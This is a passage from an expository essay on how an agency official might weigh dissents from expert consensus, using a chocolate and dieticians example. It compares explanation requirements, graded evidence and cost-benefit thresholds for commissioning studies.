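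Making an explanation sufficient for a hearing, but not necessary, avoids that loss because a dissenter can still get a hearing by offering a proof instead. How well the rule works depends on what counts as an explanation. The agency will hold about 18 investigations for each right dissent it finds if any fluent story earns a hearing, but only about three if the story has to pass the checks first. A hearing must also lead only to an investigation, not to acceptance of the dissent. At 34 percent confidence in the dissent, the official has good reason to commission a study but no reason to announce that dieticians are wrong.

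Graded evidence wastes the least information. Unlike the other two policies, it also lets the official consider the stakes and treat a dissent about a food that millions of people eat differently from one about a rare candy. If a study costs $200,000 and catching a real harm is worth $4 million, the study pays for itself whenever the chance of harm is above 5 percent. An unexplained dissent, at 2.6 percent, falls short. If catching the harm is worth $20 million, the threshold drops to 1 percent, and even an unexplained dissent justifies a study.

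This policy's weakness is that it needs numbers nobody has measured, so an official can choose a ratio of 20 if she wants to believe the system, or 2 if she doesn't. She can limit this bias by writing down the starting figure and the ratios before anyone reads the explanation, and by trying a range of values. If ratios of 3 and 10 lead to the same decision, she doesn't need to settle which is right.

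An agency can combine the second and third policies. It would guarantee a hearing to any dissent whose explanation passes the checks, consider other dissents when the stakes are high or the first-order evidence is strong, and let the odds determine what anyone should believe. In the chocolate case, the result is much the same as applying the requirement in full, except that the official keeps the file open, so a positive study could still change her mind even if nobody ever learned why the dieticians had been wrong.
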